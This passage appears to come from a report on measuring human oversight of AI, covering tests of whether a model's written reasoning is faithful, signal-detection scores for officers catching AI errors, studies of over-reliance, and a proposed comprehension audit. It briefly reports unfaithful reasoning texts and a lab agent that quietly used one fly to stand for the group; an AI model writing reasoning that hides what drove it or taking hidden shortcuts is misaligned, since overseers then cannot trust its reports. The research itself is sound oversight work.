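The bank can measure the first link, between the model's written reasoning and what actually drove its recommendation, without involving its officers. An examiner changes one consideration at a time in an application until the recommendation reverses, then checks whether that consideration appears as the reason in the original reasoning. The examiner can also plant hints, such as a note that the branch manager expects a refusal, and check whether the note appears in the reasoning when it changes the recommendation.

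To test the second link, officers read the reasoning and answer questions about what it says, such as which figure the conclusion rests on, which ideas the model raised and then dropped, and whether any statement started as a guess. The examiner marks the answers against the text, not against what the model did, so an officer who correctly reports an unfaithful text gets full marks. The examiner should ask separately what the officer thinks actually drove the recommendation. Novak might answer that the text attributes it to the trading history but that her rerun points to the cash flow.

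Suppose the bank does this with 40 files and gets these results for one officer:

| | Faithful text | Unfaithful text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer read it correctly | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Officer misread it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The texts were faithful in 60% of the files, and the officer read 85% of all the texts correctly. Reading gave her the true rationale in 22 files, or 55%. A course in careful reading could raise that to 60% at most, so the bank would do better to look for a model that writes more faithful reasoning, or to give officers time to rerun doubtful files. If the bank knew only the 55% figure, it might send her on the course.

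The examiner should count the 22 files directly. Multiplying the two percentages would give 51%, but that method works only if the two kinds of failure are unrelated, and they may not be. *Lie to Me* (2026), an evaluation of open-weight reasoning models, cites evidence that unfaithful reasoning texts tend to be longer, which could also make them harder to read.

Neither score should include the officers' ratings of how easy the texts were to read, because an officer can find a text easy even if it is unfaithful or they misread it.

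## Testing whether understanding improves oversight

An officer who can predict the bank's model and reads its reasoning correctly might still accept its wrong recommendations. She may be in a hurry, or she may not think to apply what she knows to the file in front of her. To find out whether understanding improves oversight, the bank has to measure officers' understanding separately from how well they catch errors, then check whether they catch more errors after learning more about the model.

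### Hits and false alarms

If an AI system is wrong on 50 of 1,000 files, an officer who accepts every output is right on 950 files but catches no errors, so a count of correct decisions is a poor measure of oversight. Signal detection theory offers a better one. Psychologists use it to score how well people pick out a faint signal from background noise. For an overseer, the signal is a wrong output. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer objects to, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that she objects to.

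*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for turning these rates into two scores, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

The theory assumes that every file makes an officer suspicious to some degree, that wrong recommendations make her more suspicious on average, and that she objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between her average suspicion of wrong recommendations and of right ones, which is 0 if she can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is how far her threshold is above the midpoint between those averages. It is positive if she is reluctant to object and negative if she objects readily.

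| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.51 |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 45 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 190 | 380 |

B catches more errors than A because he objects more often, not because he is better at recognising them. He catches five more errors but raises 190 more false alarms, or 38 for each extra error caught. If every objection leads to a 20-minute close reading, those false alarms take about 63 hours. B's approach is better for the bank only if a missed error costs it more than 38 unnecessary readings.

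An objection should lead to a close reading, not an automatic reversal. If the bank reversed every recommendation that A objected to, the number of correct decisions would fall from 950 to 800. Reversing every recommendation that B objected to would lower it to 615. Errors are so rare that only 40 of A's 230 objections are justified. If every objection reversed a decision and all mistakes were equally serious, an officer with A's sensitivity should object to only about 14 files. She would then correct about 9 errors and reverse about 5 correct recommendations, for a total of 954 correct decisions.

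*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a general model of advice-taking, in which people do better by leaning towards accepting advice when the AI is more accurate than they are. However, it counts acceptance rather than objection as the response, so a negative c means a person is readier to accept advice. Anyone comparing criterion scores across studies has to check which response each study counts.

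The scores are also uncertain when there are few errors. If A catches 40 of 50 errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 89% (a 95% interval). The gap of 0.15 between the officers' d′ scores has a margin of error of about 0.6, so the bank can't say which officer is more sensitive. The gap of 0.51 in c has a margin of about 0.3, so B does seem to object more readily.

The formulas fail when an officer catches every error, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. With it, an officer who caught 20 errors out of 20 would get a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

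This correction can mislead when the numbers of right and wrong files are very different. An officer who accepted all 1,000 recommendations would still get a d′ of 0.94, because 0.5/51 is larger than 0.5/951. The bank should also report the raw counts.

The formulas also assume that an officer's suspicion varies as much among right recommendations as among wrong ones. If some errors are obvious and others are almost invisible, her suspicion will vary more among the wrong ones. A change in her readiness to object could then be mistaken for a change in her sensitivity.

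### Planting known errors

In ordinary work, the bank doesn't know which recommendations are wrong, so it can't count hits. It can plant errors that it already knows about:

1. A credit specialist collects applications and works out the right decision on each from the lending rules.
2. She selects files on which the model was wrong. She can create more by altering the accounts and rerunning the model.
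3. A colleague checks all the files independently, including those on which the model was right.
4. The bank mixes the files into the officers' normal queue and records their objections.
5. Someone removes the planted files before the bank acts on them.

An officer might find an error that the specialist missed, and without the independent check the bank would count her correct finding as a false alarm.

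The bank must also decide how common the errors should be. If the model is wrong on half the files, an officer can review 50 errors among 100 files in five hours, at three minutes a file. But she will probably notice the high error rate and object more readily than usual. At the normal rate of one error in 20, she would need 50 hours to see 50 errors. The bank could instead give 50 officers 100 files each, with five errors per officer. This would measure the group's hit rate fairly precisely, but each officer's only very roughly.

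Gaube and colleagues point out that whether overseers catch errors depends on how easy the errors are to spot as well as on the overseers' ability. A bank that planted only obvious errors, such as unpaid taxes in plain view, would get a hit rate that overstated its overseers' ability. As with the prediction test, the result doesn't cover faults that nobody has discovered.

### Changing what officers understand

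The bank can measure understanding with its 40-file prediction test, using different files from the planted-error review and holding it on a different day. If both scores came from the same files, one lucky guess could raise both. Taking the prediction test might also alert officers to the model's faults, so half of them should take it after reviewing the planted errors.

Suppose the officers who predict the model best also catch the most errors. Their understanding may be the reason, but they may also know the lending rules better or be more conscientious. Or they may understand the model better because they learned about it from the errors they caught at work.

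To settle this, the bank could randomly assign some officers to a two-hour course on the model's faults and the rest to a two-hour course on something else. The groups would then differ only by chance and by the course they took. Detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 70% would take about 350 reviews of planted errors in each group, for example 18 officers reviewing 20 errors each. In practice the bank would need more, because some officers are better at catching errors than others.

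A course might improve oversight without improving understanding. Officers who hear about the model's faults may trust it less and object more often, or they may spend longer on each file. An explanation shown alongside a recommendation can have the same effects, or the opposite ones if people find it reassuring.

The two scores help to separate these possibilities. Distrust alone should make c more negative and leave d′ about the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this distinction to written accounts of an AI system's procedure. A long account might lower d′ by making an error look convincing, or it might shift c by giving the overseer more steps to doubt. The overseers in that study are language models, so the bank would still have to test its officers.

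Extra time could raise d′ without better understanding of the model, so the bank should set a fixed time for each file. The comparison course should warn officers just as strongly that the model makes mistakes, without saying which ones. If understanding helps, officers who learned about quarterly accounts should catch more errors involving those accounts, but they shouldn't catch more of the errors the course didn't cover, such as a misplaced decimal point.

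### Mediation

A statistical method called mediation analysis estimates how much of the course's effect came through understanding. In its simplest form:

total effect = direct effect + (*a* × *b*)

Here *a* is the effect of the course on understanding, and *b* is the effect of understanding on catching errors among officers who took the same course. Suppose the course raises the prediction score by 4 files out of 40 and the hit rate by 10 percentage points. Among officers who took the same course, each extra file predicted correctly is associated with a hit rate 1.5 points higher. The analysis would attribute 6 of the 10 points (4 × 1.5) to understanding and the other 4 to something else, such as distrust.

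This result depends on assumptions that the experiment doesn't guarantee, because the bank randomized only who took the course, not how well each officer understood the model. If conscientious officers do better on both tests, *b* will be too large, and the bank will attribute some of the effect of conscientiousness to understanding. The same problem arises if the course makes some officers more interested in their work and that interest improves both scores.

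The formula also assumes that understanding came before the improvement in oversight, that it helps both groups equally, and that the test measures it accurately. A test with a lot of random error usually makes *b* too small. So comparing courses that teach different faults would be more convincing than a mediation analysis of one course.

### Supervising a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 people used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code failed a set of automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

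The study measured three kinds of oversight separately. Perceived oversight was how confident participants felt and how thoroughly they thought they had checked. Behavioural oversight was what they did, such as reading the code or running their own tests. Effective oversight was whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed. Their ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed.

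Most people did check the code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers traced how far people got with each silent defect:

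| Stage reached | Number of silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, such as reading the code directly. The most common failure was doing some checking but not checking a relevant risk. In five cases, participants saw the evidence but misread it. One participant, who had accepted the code after running the tests, said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation".

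This suggests that a lack of understanding led people to miss defects, but the study did not test their understanding separately. The closest measure was their rating of their own Python skills. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and Python skill reflects understanding of the subject rather than of the agent's reasons for writing what it did.

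People also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Someone who finds a defect then needs time to fix it, so this difference doesn't show that more time would help people catch the defects they missed.

After three tasks, the researchers showed all participants their results so far. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Feedback may have taught them what to look for, but everyone received it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

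A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is weak evidence. The share of defects fixed also varied between tasks, from 8% in one to 75% in another. The measure of effective oversight leaves out false alarms on correct code, so it can't distinguish skill at spotting defects from a general readiness to object.

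### Evidence that helps raters

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied raters who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while people working without it averaged 75.1%. But on 280 sentences the checker had low confidence and did worse than people, and the researchers studied what kind of help would improve human ratings of those sentences.

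They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the checker's work. Average accuracy on the 280 sentences was clearly higher than without help only in the group that saw the search results and selected quotations, without the checker's reasoning or verdict. Those raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% without help.

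Splitting the sentences by whether the checker's verdict was right helps explain why. When the verdict was right, the quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

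Over-reliance is accepting an AI system's wrong output because of too much trust, and under-reliance is rejecting its correct output because of too little. The checker's reasoning and verdict reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, with no clear overall gain. Showing raters a debate between opposing verdicts neither helped nor harmed them.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters had improved to 82.7% accuracy across all the sentences, and the quotations no longer made a clear difference on the difficult ones. Showing raters the checker's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A bank that tested a new screen only on its first day could therefore misjudge how useful it would be a few months later.

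Nobody tested whether the raters understood why the checker reached its verdicts. The quotations mainly gave them information about the subject, which was enough to improve their judgements. The equivalent in the haulage firm's case would be to show officers the relevant page of the accounts without the model's recommendation or reasons. An officer could see from that page that £21,000 was a quarterly figure and still not know how the model would treat the next firm's accounts.

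### A clear model with unnoticed mistakes

Earlier researchers had found that people can predict a model's output well without catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 people, who used a model to help estimate the prices of New York flats. Some saw the model's formula and others only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of a flat, but everyone saw the same flats and, for nearly all of them, the same predicted prices.

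In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed those predictions no more closely than other participants did, even though following them exactly would have made their estimates more accurate.

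The researchers had added a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued each bathroom at $350,000, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not. Seeing the formula gave them the information they needed to spot the mistake, but it seems to have made them less likely to correct it. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

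In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model. This time, those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers suspected the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They also thought people who had just predicted the model's high price might have stuck to it when making their own estimate.

They tested the distraction idea in a fourth experiment, in which people no longer had to predict the model's output. Without a warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than people who didn't, as before. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, both groups corrected it more, and seeing the formula made no clear difference. This fits the idea that the formula had distracted people, and it shows that a short warning can help.

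A person can therefore know what price the model will give a flat without asking whether that price makes sense. The bank's two-part question, about what the model will recommend and what the bank should do, would help officers practise both prediction and judgement.

The participants were members of the public using a simple formula, and bank officers checking a language model might behave differently. The researchers also describe how understanding the model did help them find its faults. They could see from its formula how much weight it gave to bathrooms, so they could invent flats that it would badly misprice. The participants, by contrast, were trying to estimate prices.

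### Predicting the AI and making the decision

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* whether an explanation that does well in a prediction test also helps with real decisions. A prediction test is a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the one researchers care about. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgment of whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

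One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the meal's actual fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people made their own judgements about the meals. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, and the rest saw the recommendation alone or had no help from the AI.

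In the proxy task, people predicted 64% of the AI's decisions whether the explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients. In the decision task, overall accuracy was also similar with both kinds of explanation. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with lists of ingredients, a difference that did not appear in the proxy task.

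People's preferences were not a reliable guide either. Most people in the proxy task preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but most in the decision task preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though they caught fewer of its mistakes. In a small follow-up study, 11 people thought aloud while making decisions, and their preferences resembled those from the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, bank officers who are asked to think aloud may work more carefully than usual.

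The average results can also be used to calculate d′ and c if a hit is defined as disagreeing with the AI when it is wrong. The same calculation works for the raters in the study by Jain and colleagues. Raters without help never saw the checker's verdicts, so their figures measure only how often their own judgements differed from those verdicts.

| Study and help given | Disagreed when the AI was wrong | Disagreed when the AI was right | d′ | c |
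|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: similar meals | 63% | 22% | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Buçinca and colleagues: ingredients | 48% | 19% | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Jain and colleagues: no help | 61.5% | 28.7% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Jain and colleagues: quotations | 64.0% | 20.7% | 1.18 | 0.23 |

These scores are approximate because they come from group averages. They suggest that similar meals helped people tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers and made them more willing to disagree with it. The quotations seem to have improved sensitivity mainly by reducing disagreement with correct answers.

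The evidence against proxy tasks is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The two kinds of explanation differed only on the six of the 24 questions that the AI got wrong, although the researchers replicated the main results of both experiments. They also compared explanations rather than people, so the study doesn't show whether a person who predicts an AI well catches more of its mistakes. It does show that a bank shouldn't choose between explanations by simulation scores alone.

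### Explanations and over-reliance

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used three datasets to test an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. People did better with its advice, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they mainly shifted the criterion, so people rejected fewer correct recommendations (false alarms) but also fewer wrong ones (hits).

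Poor explanations may be only part of the reason people over-rely on AI. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people decide whether checking an explanation is worth the effort. In five experiments, 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze and the explanation were, and on how much money people could earn. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions.

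This qualifies the finding by Bansal and colleagues. An explanation can help if it makes checking easy enough and people have a reason to check. Explanations of the bank's model might therefore fail because officers have 200 files to finish by Friday. The same explanations might work if officers had fewer files or if each explanation linked to the relevant page of the accounts.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found less over-reliance among experts who had a strong reason to think. The 23 experienced quiz players in the study competed in teams with AI partners. Each team gave its own answer before seeing the AI's suggestions, so the researchers could see how the suggestions changed it. Teams abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases, and missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion.

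Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of a team's two AI partners agreed with the team's wrong answer. An AI system that shares an officer's mistake could make her just as hard to persuade. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often, which is consistent with the benefit of quotations for fact-checkers. But the features that made people trust an explanation, such as quotations, differed from those that indicated a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning, so a quotation helps only if people check that it supports the claim.

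The quiz also provides some evidence that knowing an AI's weaknesses is useful. In another part of the game, AI partners could answer on their own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could silence a partner, and they did so more often on topics where AI systems tended to do badly, such as music, so they had learned where their partners failed, though not necessarily why. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by silencing partners, although they usually did so later than was best.

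Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the field should rely less on explanations constructed afterwards and instead have qualified experts verify an AI system's outputs in practice. The success of the quotations supports part of this view. But Buijsman's point about earlier studies applies here too. If an explanation didn't improve people's understanding, its failure to improve oversight is weak evidence that understanding doesn't help.

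### How many studies measured understanding

Of the seven studies of human overseers and advice-takers, only Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study reports both how well people could predict a model and whether the same people corrected its mistakes. The people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model better but corrected it less. This result compares groups, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who predicted the model best were worse at correcting it.

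Buçinca et al. measured prediction in one group of people and decisions in another. In the decision task, they measured understanding only by asking people to rate their own. These ratings were about the same for both kinds of explanation, although people caught more mistakes with one kind than with the other. Dissanayake et al., Jain et al. and Gor et al. did not test understanding separately. The main results from Bansal et al. and Vasconcelos concern accuracy and reliance.

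The clearest benefits came from quotations from sources, a warning about an unusual flat, and a test with a refund, all of which directed people's attention to the case itself. Knowing the AI's weaknesses appeared to help the quiz teams, and knowing the formula helped the researchers who were looking for its faults. None of the seven studies taught a random half of its participants about a system's real faults, tested what they had learned, and then counted how many of those faults they caught in normal work.

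## Checking understanding across a development team

The bank's loan officers review one file at a time, but other people have to understand the software around the model. Suppose five developers use coding agents to build a program that converts every cash-flow figure to a yearly one before it reaches the model. The agents write thousands of lines of code, and the developers approve all of it after reading only some. Testing each developer on 40 loan files would not show whether the team understands the code it approved.

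AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the label doesn't require anyone to understand the work. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

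### Learning a library with and without AI

People who hand work to AI may lose skills they already have, and they may also fail to learn things they would otherwise have picked up on the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the effect on learning in a randomised experiment. According to Anthropic, which published a summary, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers. All of them used Python at least once a week, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that get on with other tasks while they wait for something. The experiment had three main stages:

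1. Everyone did a 10-minute warm-up without AI.
2. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two features using Trio, with instructions and some starter code. One group also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution if they asked.
3. Everyone took a 25-minute quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

Participants knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as possible. Most questions tested whether they could find bugs, read code and explain concepts, which people need to do when they check code written by AI.

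The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. With a gap that size, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time. The gap was widest on debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

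| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix bugs | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
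| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz came right after the task, so it doesn't measure what people would remember a month later.

The experiment can't show whether experienced developers lose what they already know, because everyone was new to Trio. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that they do. They apply what Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise the skills they will need when it fails. They recommend that organisations rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their professional skills in use. Their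 position paper draws on earlier research and adds no new measurements of skill loss.

### Approving code that someone else wrote

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues show how developers come to approve code they don't understand. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, although code that passes can still contain silent defects like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Some also trusted agents in areas where they knew too little to check. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

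Another developer read and approved every line. In meetings, colleagues would make decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Expecting questions may therefore encourage people to understand what they approve.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at near the average speed, so the agent's answer was close enough to pass. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

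An agent's steps can take a long time to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Some errors are also hard to see in the results. In another of the laboratory's tasks, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. Python numbers video frames from zero and MATLAB, another language, numbers them from one, so an agent that mixed the two could shift every label by one frame and the graph would still look plausible.

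The interviews and fieldwork explain why understanding might decline, but neither measured this over time. Passi is an author of all three papers, so they are not fully independent.

Bodkin and colleagues measured how reviewers' comments changed over time, but not how their understanding changed. They studied 2,135 public code repositories, mostly from AI developers. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the rate of comments per thousand lines fell by 54% for code with no detected AI use. For code with detected AI use, it ended up 64% below the early 2024 rate. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor nearly tripled the amount of code they submitted. If reviewers had kept writing the same number of comments, the rate would have fallen by about this much. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before while giving each line less attention.

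### When AI helps people learn

AI can help or harm learning. Zhu and colleagues cite Kestin and colleagues, who found that a structured AI tutor helped people learn, and Bastani and colleagues, who found that people who had used AI without restrictions did worse when they later worked without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments, in which AI often improves the work people are doing but leaves their later unassisted performance the same or worse, and the result depends heavily on how the assistance works. The paper warns that organisations can easily measure what people produce with their existing skills but have much less information about whether people are acquiring new ones. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

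*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do. Some said they had learned new skills with it, and 37% described work they previously could not have done. These are self-reports, and a person can complete such work without understanding it, as the developer who shipped the Go feature may have done.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a programming practice and contest site that does not enforce any ban on AI. The paper argues that two people can submit the same AI-assisted work even though one used AI to support practice and the other used it to avoid practising. Contests that forbid AI seem to select people who have acquired the skill. The study is observational, but it supports testing people without AI to tell these two kinds of user apart.

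### How a comprehension audit works

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors examine whether the people responsible for AI-assisted work understand it. Bodkin and colleagues designed it for companies that build the most advanced AI models, partly to put Lin and colleagues' Cognitive Integrity Threshold into practice. Regulators already examine pilots and nuclear reactor operators, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes AI development depend on staff showing that they understand what they are building.

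The auditors examine one contribution at a time. A contribution is a meaningful piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or a completed experiment. It may include hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. The audit has six steps:

1. Auditors with long-term access to the company select a contribution. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that produces much more code while its reviewers comment less. They study the work without telling the team.
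2. The auditors give the team short notice of a meeting, so that its members can't make up for poor understanding. They can require particular people to attend. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold.
3. The team answers questions for up to 90 minutes, much as a student defends a thesis. Members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or generate answers. They must say if an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work.
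4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for fixing gaps in less important areas. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
5. The team can correct the draft report and appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team more time to prepare. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.
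6. After a failure, the company must halt the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the company must suspend the unit's authority to release anything and withdraw affected releases.

Managers may not discipline anyone over the result. The required depth of understanding depends on the topic:

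| Required depth | Topics | Example for the bank's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and the process the team followed | What does the program do with accounts that cover 18 months? |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Which kinds of accounts did the program get wrong in testing? |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | The team need not explain why the model overlooks overdue tax |

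Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with a fictional team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader describes the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, and the leader says the software leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, another member finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody in the room knows whether one ever has. Colleagues had reviewed every change to this code, and the software had passed all its automatic checks.

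Comprehension audits are still a proposal, and nobody appears to have tried one. Bodkin and colleagues say their grading criteria are immature and propose a pilot in which a failure would not halt anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

### How many audits a company needs

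Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. One random audit has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding no failure, and *n* audits have a probability of (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance *p* of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Solving for *n* gives:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *n* is rounded up to a whole number. If 25% of contributions would fail and the company wants a 99% chance of finding at least one of them, the formula gives ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or about 16.01, so the company needs 17 audits.

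The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only a fraction *s*, *f* becomes *s* × *f*. At a failure rate of 10%, perfect auditors need 22 audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure. Auditors who notice only 70% of failures find them in 7% of audits, so they need ln(0.1) / ln(0.93) audits, which rounds up to 32.

| Failure rate | 90% chance: perfect auditors | 90% chance: auditors who notice 70% | 99% chance: perfect auditors | 99% chance: auditors who notice 70% |
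|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 65 | 90 | 130 |
| 10% | 22 | 32 | 44 | 64 |
| 25% | 9 | 12 | 17 | 24 |

The 70% figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured how many failures auditors notice. Auditors could also fail a team that understands its work. If they did this in 5% of audits, 22 audits would have a 68% chance of producing at least one false failure, even if every team understood everything. Each false failure would halt a release, so the company needs the appeal process as well as skilled auditors.

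A clean record is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 17 random audits by perfect auditors found no failures, as many as 16% of all contributions could still plausibly fail. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If most of them came from one department and the auditors spent the quarter in another, they would be less likely to find one.

### Rehearsed answers

Zhu and colleagues warn that an assessor can mistake rehearsed answers for understanding. Short notice makes it harder to rehearse, and unexpected follow-up questions help, as they do with loan officers. But a developer could still spend the evening before the meeting asking an AI to explain the code.

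Cramming does some good because it helps the team understand the audited work better, but it also makes that work unrepresentative of the unaudited work. Suppose 25% of contributions would fail an unannounced audit, but with notice, half of those teams could cram well enough to pass. Seventeen audits with notice would then have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, instead of 99% without notice.

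### Understanding spread over a team

No single person can explain every part of a large project, so Bodkin and colleagues require only that each important aspect has at least one responsible person who can answer for it. Zhu and colleagues also expect the members of a group to be able to combine what they know, examine their disagreements, and continue doing both when people leave.

A team can satisfy the weaker standard and still miss a problem that spans two people's work. One of the bank's developers might know that the program treats accounts that don't state a period as yearly. Another might know that new firms often leave the period out. Unless they have talked, neither knows that the program will misread many new firms' accounts. The grading criteria cover how components work together, so auditors should ask questions that nobody can answer by knowing only one component.

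A team that relies on one person for an answer may also fail as soon as she leaves. Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the rest of the team about two months to regain the understanding if they want to keep building on an important system. Auditors could reduce this risk by recording how many people can answer questions on each topic.

### What developers do not have to explain

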